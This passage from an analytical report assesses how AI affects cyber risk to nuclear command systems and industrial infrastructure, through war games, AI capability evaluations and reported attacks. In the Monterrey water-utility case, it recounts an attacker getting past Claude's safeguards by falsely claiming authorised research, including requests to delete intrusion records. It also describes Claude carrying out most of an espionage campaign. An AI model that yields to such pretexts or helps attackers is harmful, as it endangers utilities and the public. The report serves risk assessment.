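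Schneider and colleagues randomly divided the teams into four groups. Teams in one group had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Teams in another learned from their intelligence service that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. A third group faced both conditions, and the fourth faced neither. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario.

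| Group | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Cyberattack on rival's NC3, second scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the cyber weapon, not vulnerable | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Has the cyber weapon, vulnerable | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| No cyber weapon, vulnerable | 28% | Just over 30%* | 0% |
| No cyber weapon, not vulnerable | 28% | Just over 30%* | 0% |

*Combined figure for the two groups without the cyber weapon. These teams wrote such an attack into their plans anyway.

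Vulnerability did not lead teams to strike first. Many players whose team was vulnerable and had no cyber weapon said being vulnerable made them more cautious, partly because they doubted that their own nuclear weapons would work. Having the cyber weapon made teams more aggressive. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned to destroy or disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 39 of them included a cyberattack on its NC3. Players seemed to trust their own cyber weapon more than they feared the neighbour's, although the instructions described both in almost the same words.

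In the game, some vulnerable teams also gave lower-ranking commanders the authority to launch, or planned to automate retaliation, so that a cyberattack could not stop them from retaliating. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if the neighbour successfully attacked its NC3. These measures reduce the pressure to strike first, but they make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

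The percentages represent few teams. If the four groups were about equal in size, around nine teams used nuclear weapons, and all of them had the cyber weapon. If the cyber weapon made no difference, the chance that all nine would have it is about 1 in 500, so the effect is probably real. The difference between 21% and 11% is only about three teams and could easily be chance.

A war game like this can show how people's choices change when one condition changes, and it can reveal options the designers did not expect, but it cannot show how often real leaders would make those choices. Only 16% of the players had nuclear expertise, nobody played the neighbour, and Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the cyber weapon unrealistically powerful. The most important limitation for the main chain is that vulnerable teams knew about their weakness from the start, rather than discovering an unexplained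 intruder in the middle of the crisis. The game is therefore good evidence against the idea that a known weakness causes panic, but weak evidence about the misreadings Acton describes.

A study's method can also affect its findings. *Evidence of the unthinkable* compared a survey with a war game on whether nuclear weapons tailored for limited use make escalation more likely. The survey suggested that they do, but the effect was smaller in the war game.

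CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from early 2023 in which experienced national security staff were given different amounts of information about how much a rival relied on AI. These differences had no observable effect on their strategy. The result does not show how players act when their own AI system warns of an attack. The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* recommends that governments fund more experimental games on how people and AI work together under pressure.

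### False alarms and the people who checked them

Past false alarms provide some evidence about that kind of pressure. In November 1979, US warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because training data had entered the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a first strike to involve far more missiles and because ground radar showed nothing. In January 1995, a Norwegian research rocket alarmed Russian radar operators, and President Boris Yeltsin activated the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch. Within minutes, the rocket was clearly heading away from Russia.

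In each case, people stopped the escalation by checking the alarm against something else, such as another sensor, the object's path or their idea of what an attack would look like. They also had enough time to do so, and in 1979 and 1995 the two sides were not in an acute crisis. These cases do not show that such checks are reliable, because we would be unlikely to have a comparable record of a check that failed and led to nuclear war.

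Checks against false alarms are weaker in a crisis, because leaders already think an attack is more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an alarm is 1,000 times more likely during a real attack than at other times. If leaders had put the chance of an attack at 1 in 10 million, the alarm raises it to only about 1 in 10,000. In a severe crisis, they might have put it at 1 in 1,000, and the same alarm raises it to about 50%. If a radar that misses only 1 in 100 real attacks then shows nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. But if leaders think there is a 50% chance that an attacker would have blinded the radar, it falls only to about a third. Fear of hacking can therefore make the radar check much less reassuring even if nobody has hacked the radar.

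A false missile warning also ends when no missiles arrive, but Acton points out that a suspected cyberattack may have no such clear end, because malicious programs can stay inactive for months.

### AI at each link

AI could affect every part of the chain, sometimes by reducing the danger. The ratings below are judgements.

| Link | How AI could increase the danger | How AI could reduce it, or what limits it |
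|---|---|---|
| Intrusion or false signal | More groups able to enter sensitive networks; stray AI agents; better fakes | Better defences; isolated networks |
| Working out the purpose | More intrusions to explain at once | Faster analysis of malicious programs |
| Attribution | More suspects with fewer recognisable habits | Faster comparison with past attacks |
| Fear of losing the ability to retaliate | Better tracking of mobile missiles and submarines | Tracking has to work in real time and find nearly all of them |
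| Decision to escalate | Warnings or advice that people trust too much | More time and clearer information |

AI could make intrusions much harder to attribute. Suppose three states can enter a nuclear network and are equally likely to have done so. A government that automatically blames its opponent is right one time in three. If AI allows nine more groups to enter, and all 12 are equally likely, the government is right one time in 12. An AI agent that strayed into the network without orders would be harder still to explain, because the state that ran it might honestly deny having attacked. Acton notes, however, that a government that knows it is unsure may respond less forcefully. That restraint would help only if leaders understood how many others could be responsible.

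Teams in the war game became aggressive when they believed they had an effective weapon against the neighbour's NC3. This suggests that if AI finds many weaknesses in a rival's networks, leaders may become overconfident even if nobody can test whether an attack would work.

AI used for warning or advice could process data faster and give leaders more time. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, accept this for well-designed automation but warn that automated systems often do badly in situations they were not built for. Petrov relied on his general sense of how a war would start, which a system following fixed rules would have lacked. People under stress may also defer to a machine, which is called automation bias. Horowitz and colleagues expect that states worried about their ability to retaliate will accept these risks most readily. They also expected cautious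 bureaucracies to be slow to adopt machine learning for nuclear operations, but they wrote before today's AI models existed. Using Russia as her case study, Zatsepina (2026) argues that AI adds speed, opacity and bias to nuclear decisions, and that differences in how nuclear powers understand deterrence could make misperception more likely.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not cover the AI systems that might inform this decision. The US had gone further in its 2022 nuclear policy review, promising to keep a human involved in all actions critical to informing the president's decision and carrying it out. A person can be involved and still accept whatever an AI system recommends, so the promise is useful only if that person has the time and independent information to disagree.

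### Isolation, redundancy and human judgement

Some experts consider nuclear command systems too isolated for hackers to reach. Acton quotes three Russian specialists, one of them a former general in the missile forces, who think Russia's systems are probably not vulnerable to cyberattack. He also quotes another influential Russian scholar who calls cyber weapons probably the most dangerous new non-nuclear threat to nuclear forces. Lindsay, in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, stresses how hard it is to gain covert control of NC3 remotely, but thinks attempts could still cause confusion and miscalculation in a crisis. Isolation is a strong argument against a hacker launching a missile but a weaker one against the main chain, because entangled systems connect to conventional networks and the target only has to believe that its defences have failed.

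Redundancy makes it unlikely that a single attack could disable all of a state's nuclear forces. Acton expects a cyberattack to delay a launch at most, since a state with enough time could find other ways to send its orders. Schneider and colleagues recommend spreading out command networks and adding routes between their parts to make attackers less confident of success. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* similarly argues that highly centralised networks can encourage deliberate escalation, but adds that complexity raises the risk of inadvertent escalation. Adding backups therefore helps most if operators can still understand the whole system and quickly tell a fault from an attack.

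The best evidence that human judgement works as a safeguard is that people stopped the known false alarms from escalating, and that 91% of war-game teams did not use nuclear weapons even after an invasion. Automatic escalation from a cyber intrusion to nuclear war therefore seems unlikely. But the same teams readily attacked the neighbour's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and some gave away the control that makes human judgement effective.

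Schneider and colleagues note that no large database of cyberattacks on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) exists, and that the technical data needed to estimate their chance of success may not exist either. Any figure for AI's contribution to the risk of nuclear war would therefore combine several guesses. If four of the probabilities in the chain could each be ten times too high or too low, their product could be wrong by a factor of 10,000 in either direction, so no numerical estimate is defensible. Governments can still compare safeguards without one. For example, an agreement not to hack each other's NC3 would mean fewer intrusions that someone could misread. Acton recommends such an agreement but admits that states could not verify it in the usual way, and that shared systems make it hard to say which networks it should cover.

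## Controlled tests of AI models on attack tasks

Researchers have much better data on how well AI models attack ordinary company networks than on how well they attack nuclear command systems. In 2026, several groups also tested models on industrial equipment. Each test reproduces only some of the steps in an attack. Risk modelers rely on such tests because they estimate how much AI helps with a step from key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities such as test scores. These estimates are less reliable when the test does not closely resemble the step.

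### Isolated tasks

The narrowest tests give a model one small target and check whether it can find and exploit the weakness there. Public benchmarks such as Cybench and BountyBench consist of such tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has about 95 of its own tasks, at four levels of difficulty. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports a later comparison in which Mythos Preview scored 68.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%.

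AISI also estimates how long a task can be, in expert working time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. It is hard to tell by how much, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and both models solved nearly all of them. Scores also stop distinguishing between models when most are close to the maximum, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* argues that this hid a large gap between the two models in turning software flaws into working attacks.

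High scores on prepared tasks may not carry over to real software. Booz Allen, a US consulting firm that sells cybersecurity services, tested models on a flaw that its testers had planted, and nearly all did very well. When it then tried nine leading models on a genuine flaw in a large, widely used piece of software, all nine scored zero, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. One flaw is a very small sample, though, and other tests suggest that models are becoming more capable. The security company Forescout found in 2025 that 55% of 50 models failed at basic research on software flaws and 93% failed to build a working attack. Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?* reports that in Forescout's new test a year later, every model completed the research tasks and half built a simple attack without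 help.

Isolated tasks measure some of the skills needed to enter the office network in an attack on infrastructure. They don't measure the skills needed for the rest of the attack, including deciding what to do next.

### Planning an attack on a plant

Frenos, an industrial security company, tested that planning work separately in October 2026. It told ten AI models about an industrial target, the access they already had, the actions they could take and the goal, and had each model arrange the actions into a plan. A simulator then determined whether the plan would reach the goal. The study comprised 16,980 tests: 13,884 single decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and 576 simulated runs.

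On complete plans, three of the six leading commercial models succeeded in 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% of attempts, while the other three succeeded in between 17.9% and 31.9%. The best foreign open-weight (freely downloadable) model reached 36.2%, and the best American open-weight model reached 5.2%. Frenos did not name any of the models (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*), so outsiders cannot check whether the weaker commercial models were older, reasoned less well or refused more often.

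The 90% success rate overstates how close the models came to a finished attack, because Frenos had already done much of an attacker's work by describing the target and listing the possible actions. Some plans left out necessary steps or assumed access the attacker did not have, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. The study did not show that a model could find a real target by itself or carry out its plan. Its results apply mainly to two links, understanding the process and designing the attack, and only for an attacker who already has good information.

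Key4biz's *L’AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* explains that Frenos also distinguished between finding a valid plan at least once and finding one reliably. The difference matters less to an attacker who can test plans before using them. If a model succeeds 36% of the time and its attempts are independent, three attempts give a 74% chance of at least one valid plan. But the attacker also has to know which plan is valid. Frenos used a simulator to check, while an attacker without an accurate model of the plant would find out only by trying the plans.

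Frenos has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells simulated attacks on OT, which operators buy to find their own weaknesses, according to its partner Claroty (2026). That is a reason to want independent replication, but it does not explain the differences between the models' results, since all the models took the same tests. Frenos may even have understated the best results, because the software guiding the models was fairly simple, as its co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin.

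### Simulated company networks

A cyber range is a simulated network where researchers can test attacks without touching real systems. The range with the most published results is AISI's "The Last Ones", which imitates a company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over fully. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

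| Model | "The Last Ones" (32 steps) | "Cooling Tower" (7 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 steps on average | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, first version | Finished 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average | Not completed; stuck in the IT part |
| GPT-5.5, first report | Finished 2 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5, later report | Finished 3 of 10 | No completion reported |
| Mythos Preview, later version | Finished 6 of 10 | Finished 3 of 10 |
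| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Stalled after about 11 steps | No separate result published |

More recent models have gone further. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete the cyber range "The Last Ones". The range will soon be too easy to show differences between the best models, as the isolated tasks already are.

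The average number of steps completed can be misleading, because an attack that completes 16 of 32 steps has not achieved half a takeover. A takeover requires every step. Small improvements in the success rate at each step can also greatly increase the chance of finishing. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that succeeded at each step 96.3% of the time would finish about three attempts in ten, and one that succeeded 98.4% of the time would finish about six. In practice, models tend to get stuck at particular steps, and AISI cannot always tell whether a model lacks the hacking skill for that step or loses track of a long task.

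Ten attempts are also too few to rule out luck as the reason for the rise from three completions to six. A model that finishes three of ten could have a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. The stronger evidence that the later Mythos Preview had improved is that it finished "Cooling Tower", which no model had done before. The first version had failed there in the ordinary IT part of the network, so its attempts did not show whether it could handle industrial controls. Sceptics would expect a model to get through the IT part and fail at the controls. However, Cooling Tower is a seven-step simulation with no defences, which makes it very different from a real plant.

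Open-weight models matter because their developers cannot withdraw them or monitor who uses them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on isolated tasks, GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in mid-2026, matched closed models released four months earlier. On the cyber range "The Last Ones", it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. If that difference is real, a model can catch up on separate skills sooner than on combining them. AISI treats the range result as the weaker evidence because it has so few ranges.

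### Industrial equipment

Booz Allen ran the most realistic published test of a whole attack on industrial equipment, which it reported in October 2026. It used a laboratory in Virginia that imitates a factory, with hundreds of devices, real industrial controllers, a SCADA system, a motor and a robotic arm. Its engineers divided the network into protected zones, as a well-run factory would. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) says that the firm did not name the two leading models it used and that it calls its findings preliminary.

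The models achieved all eight goals that Booz Allen had set. In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of the network to the control zone and act there. In another, a model found, took control of and moved the robotic arm. When an attempt to alter the operators' screens had no effect, the model diagnosed the problem and succeeded on a later try. At the start of the year, the International AI Safety Report had found that AI systems were poor at recovering from failed attempts like this.

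Unlike Frenos, Booz Allen gave the models no engineering documents. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set in its lab* (2026) reports that the models were told only the boundaries of the network, while InfoCom mentions some general instructions as well. The models worked out the layout themselves and recognised one device as critical to safety. They also found a server with open connections to 14 industrial devices. An intruder could have used it to command the controllers and falsify what the operators' screens showed at the same time. A skilled engineer could have done most of this work, but the models were faster than the several specialists who used to need days for it.

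Firewalls and separation between zones slowed the models or blocked some actions, and a setting on the equipment stopped one attempt to start the motor remotely, but the models often found another way. A person also had to approve each use of a security flaw and each physical action, which probably made the test safer than a real attack and may have filtered out some mistakes.

Forescout used AI to adapt an existing attack from one model of industrial controller to another. This worked, but the researchers had to supply technical context, correct false leads and guide the AI out of dead ends. The last stage alone took eight and a half hours and about $536 in AI fees. Wieczorek's "three dollars and three minutes" for studying a rare system looks optimistic by comparison, although the cost is still small for a criminal group. When the researchers tried to extend the attack, they permanently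 disabled the device. An attacker who made the same mistake would lose the chance to use the controller on the planned day and might reveal the intrusion.

Other tests suggest that AI also saves time for people who already know the field. To help defenders, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. They needed far less time than before, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*. Alias Robotics' *Dragos OT CTF 2025* reports that the company's AI agent finished in the top ten of a hacking contest on industrial systems, against human teams. Both companies were describing their own products.

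None of these results shows that a model can cause lasting physical damage. Moving a robotic arm once is a physical effect, but power stations and water plants have control programs that continually correct the process. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) and most other academic tests concentrate on office networks and websites. *PLCBench* (2026) tests physical effects by having AI agents attack a real controller connected to a simulated process that responds to its commands. A controller can accept a command that does not affect the process, or one that the control program overwrites a moment later. *PLCBench* therefore scores how far the agent gets, from reaching the controller to keeping the process in an abnormal state, and confirms the effect with independent measurements.

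### People with and without AI

Tests of AI agents leave out human users, so they cannot measure uplift directly. AISI commissioned the largest trial of uplift from RAND. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) randomly gave half of 157 participants access to AI and had everyone attempt three complete attack chains. The participants ranged from novices to people with technical training, but none were expert hackers.

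AI mostly made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a chain. Almost nobody finished the two harder ones, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Novices gained most on the first questions, perhaps because AI taught them the basics or encouraged them to continue.

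A trial of this size can fail to find a statistically significant result even when AI has a sizeable effect. Suppose 8 of 40 novices finish an attack chain without AI and 15 of 40 finish it with AI. A difference that large would arise by chance roughly one time in ten even if AI made no difference. The same gain in percentage points can also represent very different relative increases. A rise from 10% to 28% would nearly triple an attacker's chance of success, while a rise from 50% to 68% would increase it by about a third.

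The trial's age is a bigger limitation than its size. It ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out before any model had finished AISI's 32-step range. Participants also had to direct the AI themselves, and a novice's lack of skill may matter much less with an agent that carries out most of the steps alone. The trial is good evidence that AI gave beginners little help with difficult attacks in 2025, but weak evidence of how much it helps them in late 2026.

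Smaller studies give conflicting evidence about who benefits most. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) analysed 2,299 messages that contestants sent to an AI assistant during a live hacking competition. People with more AI expertise gave it better instructions, while novices' poor instructions led to errors and failed tasks. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed a novice who used an AI agent on hacking challenges and found that the agent made getting started easier. This is consistent with the early gains in the RAND trial, but the study is about learning, and one person's experience is weak evidence about attackers in general.

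Safeguards also affect the results. Half of the RAND participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more further messages. The *Cyber Weapon Index* reports that every US company whose leading models Booz Allen had tested was restricting autonomous attacks by October 2026. But the restrictions are uneven. One model declined a task that a version of it adapted for security work carried out. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open-weight models. A trial that uses only restricted models may therefore understate the uplift for attackers who can get around the restrictions or download a less restricted model.

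The RAND trial did not require participants to understand or attack a physical process, so it does not show how far AI can replace an engineer's knowledge.

### Conditions missing from the tests

| Design | Links it measures | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated tasks | Some of the skills for entry | Choosing the next step, defenders, the plant |
| Frenos planning study | Understanding a target, designing an attack | Gathering the information, carrying out the plan, defenders |
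| AISI ranges | Spreading through a network after entry; reaching industrial controls | Entry, active defenders, lasting physical effects |
| Booz Allen laboratory | Crossing into the control network, a brief physical effect | Staff who respond, lasting damage, a real plant's history |
| *PLCBench* | Turning access to a controller into a lasting effect | The earlier steps, a full-sized plant |
| RAND trial | Uplift for less skilled people in general hacking | Industrial systems, autonomous agents, newer models |

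The most important omission from the network ranges is probably active defenders. Nobody monitors AISI's ranges, and a model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. If each of the 32 steps carried a 5% chance of alerting someone who then shut the intruder out, only 19% of attempts would go unnoticed through every step, and a model that now finishes six attempts in ten would finish little more than one in ten. A more careful model might set off fewer alarms but would probably work more slowly. AISI has some evidence from a real system, its own cloud network, where AI models found genuine weaknesses but monitoring software flagged some of their activity. People working closely with the models got better results than the models did alone. Many small utilities have no such monitoring software, so an undefended range may represent them fairly well.

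The models in Booz Allen's laboratory mapped the network themselves, so not knowing a plant's layout is less of an obstacle to attackers than it used to be. But Booz Allen's engineers had assembled that factory for testing, and nobody has tested how well a model copes with the undocumented quirks of a working plant. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that the security company Kaspersky expects attackers to benefit as industrial firms ask public AI models about their OT problems. For that to happen, the information would have to reach later models or leak in some other way, which is possible but unproven.

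Short tests also cannot measure whether an agent can stay hidden for a long time. *AgentCyberRange* stops each task after two hours, while intruders in Ukraine and Poland stayed hidden for months before they acted. An agent that finishes tasks quickly may still be bad at waiting, and a long wait gives defenders more chances to find it.

Some test conditions make models look weaker than they would be in an attack. AISI limits how much text a model can process in each attempt, and the best models were still improving when they reached it. Booz Allen's *The offensive frontier AI as the attacker* (2026) argues that tests of a model alone understate the risk, because attackers will combine it with tools and supporting software. An attacker can also spend months preparing for one target, while testers usually run the same setup on every model.

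A regional blackout depends most on the number of sites attacked, but each of these tests scored attacks on a single network or plant. Labour costs would be a minor obstacle to attacking many sites. One full-length attempt at "The Last Ones" with Claude Opus 4.6 cost AISI about $85. Even if a model that could finish the test cost ten times as much, attempts on 100 such networks would cost $85,000, far below the $1 million that RAND assigns to an OC3 operation. Reliability would be a bigger obstacle. At a success rate of 30%, attackers would have to try about 170 sites to take over 50, and each of the 120 failures would leave traces that a defender might find.

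## Reported attacks in which AI was used

Real attackers face much of what laboratory tests leave out, such as defenders who respond and equipment not set up for an experiment. But investigators rarely see how an attacker used AI, so reports of real attacks are often vaguer than test results about what AI contributed. By December 2026, only a few public reports gave direct evidence of AI use in an attack on infrastructure. Journalists and officials have connected AI with several other attacks mainly because of their timing.

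### The water utility near Monterrey

The best-documented case is an intrusion at the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area in Mexico. In February 2026, researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of files from a hacking campaign against Mexican government organisations. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* analyses more than 350 of the files that concern the utility, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

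The attacker used OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data and write up the results in Spanish, and Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work. After entering the office network in January 2026, the attacker told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that passes data between the office and control systems, and identified it as a valuable target although nobody had told it anything about industrial equipment. It then studied the manufacturer's documentation, compiled likely passwords and tried them automatically on the server's login page. None of them worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker got any further.

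Claude also wrote a 17,000-line program for moving through the network and stealing data, and corrected it whenever part of it failed. Dragos says such work, which used to take days or weeks, took hours. The methods were public and well known. Dragos concludes that the models added no new ability to attack industrial equipment, but that conclusion applies to the models of early 2026, which were weaker than those that later reached the controls in Booz Allen's laboratory.

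The attacker had shown no interest in the control systems until Claude pointed them out. AI could increase the number of attempts to reach such systems by drawing criminals' attention to them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals break into the office networks of 1,000 utilities a year and look for a way to the controls in 2% of those break-ins. If AI raises that share to 20%, the number of attempts rises from 20 to 200, even if the criminals are no more skilled. Most would still be thieves with no reason to cause a blackout, so the risk of a catastrophe would rise much less than the number of attempts.

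People still chose the victims and got around the models' safeguards. SC Media reports that the attacker pretended to have permission to look for security flaws. When Claude flagged requests to delete records of the intrusion, the attacker overcame its objections by claiming to be doing authorised research.

Nobody has publicly identified the attacker. SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* describes a single hacker, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* describes a small group. If one person did break into nine agencies in two and a half months, that is closer to what RAND expects of an OC3 team than of a lone OC2 professional. However, weak security at the agencies could also explain the attacker's success. According to SC Media, Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute have dismissed the reported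 breach.

### How much labour AI saved

An earlier espionage case gives some idea of how much human work AI can replace. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Only a handful of the attacks succeeded.

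Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, from exploring networks to sorting stolen data. People picked the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign, such as whether to move from exploring a network to breaking in. Claude's mistakes also slowed the attackers. It sometimes reported passwords that did not work, or presented public information as secret.

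If people do only 10 to 20% of the work, the same staff could in principle attack five to ten times as many organisations. That is an upper limit, because the decisions left to people may be the slowest part and someone has to check the model's claims. SC Media reports that Claude executed about 75% of the commands sent to government computers in the Mexican campaign, but that percentage doesn't measure the hours saved either, because an AI agent may issue many commands where an experienced person would need one.

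Both cases are evidence about office networks, not about how much of an engineer's work AI can do once the attackers reach the machinery.

Less capable attackers can now get similar help from software built by others. In November 2026 the FBI warned about a freely available AI hacking agent whose creator had published it for authorised security tests. Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026) is sensational but quotes the warning at length. It reports that some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining extensive access in under three hours. Energy companies were among the targets. According to IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026), the security company Recorded Future counted nearly 3,000 servers running the agent, twice as many as a month earlier. Some of these servers may belong to legitimate testers,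 and the count does not show how many were used in attacks.

### AI-written scripts for industrial controllers

In August 2026 five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) issued advisory AA26-231A, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, about attackers who were using AI against industrial equipment. It describes scripts, generated with AI from public information, that can read and change data in the widely used Siemens S7 controllers. The attackers look for controllers that are connected directly to the internet, which lets them bypass the office network, and they disguise their scripts as ordinary monitoring software. AI therefore helps them both prepare the attack and communicate with the controllers.

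The agencies think the attackers are probably studying particular facilities and practising on particular controllers to prepare for later disruption. The attackers have already read data from and written data to controllers, but the agencies report no physical damage. A summary by the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, also distinguishes this preparation from confirmed destructive attacks.

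The advisory is stronger evidence than most of what security companies publish, because five agencies back it and none of them sells security products or services. But it does not name an attacker or give the number of victims. The agencies do not explain how they know that AI generated the scripts or how much people had to correct them. They also write that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required", but give no measurement.

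Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks makes the same claim more concretely in an interview for *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026). Attackers used to have to buy equipment or study its technical manuals before they could target it. AI can shorten the reading, and it may also let attackers who don't mind failing at first do without some of the practice equipment.

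### Attacks that happened at the same time

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers struck the control equipment of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. According to The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026), the state's IT agency described the attacks as coordinated because their timing, means of access and targets were similar. One town's treatment plant stopped, and the town asked residents to use as little water as possible. Another town lost communication with two water towers and several sewage pumping stations but ran them by hand. The agency did not mention AI and could not yet tell whether one attacker was behind all the incidents.

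Similar attacks followed elsewhere. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* cites unnamed sources for the number of states and a possible link to Iran. Sabin reports that some towns lost water pressure and advised residents to boil their water as a precaution. Suspicion of Iran first came largely from outside the government. Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026) quotes the security company Tenable, which suspected CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, because the group had attacked small water utilities before. Musheno's *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (2026) treats the attacks as Iranian and months in preparation, based partly on press reports.

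Also in July, a cyberattack shut down a small British power plant for four days. The Telegraph first reported it in August and blamed hackers linked to Iran. World Israel News' *Iranian hackers shut down UK power plant for days* (2026) recounts that the British energy department confirmed an incident at a small generator and said the wider energy system was never at risk. The department's statement did not name Iran. Mueller told Sabin he had medium confidence that the same attacker was behind the British and American attacks. He also said outsiders did not know the type of plant or which devices the hackers had reached.

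Neither the Minnesota agency nor the British government has said that the attackers used AI. The attacks have been linked to AI mostly because of the August advisory, which appeared a few weeks after them. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* claims in its headline that such software is hitting American infrastructure "at an unprecedented scale", which the advisory does not say, and then discusses Minnesota. Sabin makes a better case for the link by pointing out that the type of controller in the advisory also played an important part in the water attacks. But controllers of this type are common in infrastructure, so two unrelated attackers could easily choose them.

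The attackers would not have needed AI. Homeland Security Newswire's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems*, by a scholar of cyber conflict, calls the methods typical of international cyberattacks, and Iran-linked hackers were already reaching exposed equipment at American utilities in 2023. AI might explain how the attackers hit so many systems in two days, but a shared weakness and months of preparation might also explain it. The United States and Iran had also been at war since February 2026, so the motive for attacks grew stronger while AI was improving, and a rise in attacks during those months could be due to either.

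OpenAI closed accounts in October 2024 that Iranian hackers had used to learn about industrial equipment, and by November 2026 Recorded Future had found AI software on servers it connects with CyberAv3ngers, according to IntelFusions. In *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (Sabin, 2026), researchers present this as evidence that AI is becoming part of Iran's attacks on infrastructure. It makes AI use in the summer attacks more plausible, but confirming it would require finding out what the hackers asked the models to do.

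In the most damaging case, attackers changed settings on refrigeration controllers at more than 700 French shops on 11 and 12 October 2026. IntelFusions reports fires, damaged equipment and food losses of tens of millions of euros. France blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards in November, although Recorded Future had not independently linked the attack to the servers it was watching. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Iran had used a Chinese AI model, but Freedom Bunker notes that he offered no evidence.

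Security researchers at Claroty have since tested what AI could have contributed in France. ynet's *לא רק טילים וכטב"מים*, an Israeli news article, reports that they used AI to repeat in 28 minutes industrial refrigeration research that had taken them about half a year. The experiment suggests that AI can save a lot of time, but the researchers already knew what they were looking for, and the model may have learned from the original work if it was public. The article says nobody has established how far AI was involved in the attacks themselves.

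The attackers in France caused physical damage at hundreds of shops within two days. This does little to weaken the argument that coordination across sites is the main obstacle to a catastrophe. The shops used similar controllers, so one method could work at all of them, and the attackers did not have to keep the refrigerators off while engineers tried to restart them. Power stations differ much more from each other. The attack is a warning mainly about industries in which hundreds of sites use the same exposed equipment.

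Later findings have made the suspicion against Iran more specific but haven't established whether AI was used. YAC News' *Iran-linked hackers target U.S. water and UK energy infrastructure* (2026) reports that on 30 November Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, accused CyberAv3ngers of weakening alarms and safety functions in attacks on the US and UK. The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign Targeting U.S. and U.K. Water and Energy Systems* (2026) adds that the group has moved from one manufacturer's equipment to several. AI could have helped the group learn to attack unfamiliar equipment, but a state-backed group could also have hired more engineers.

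### Intrusions that nobody ordered

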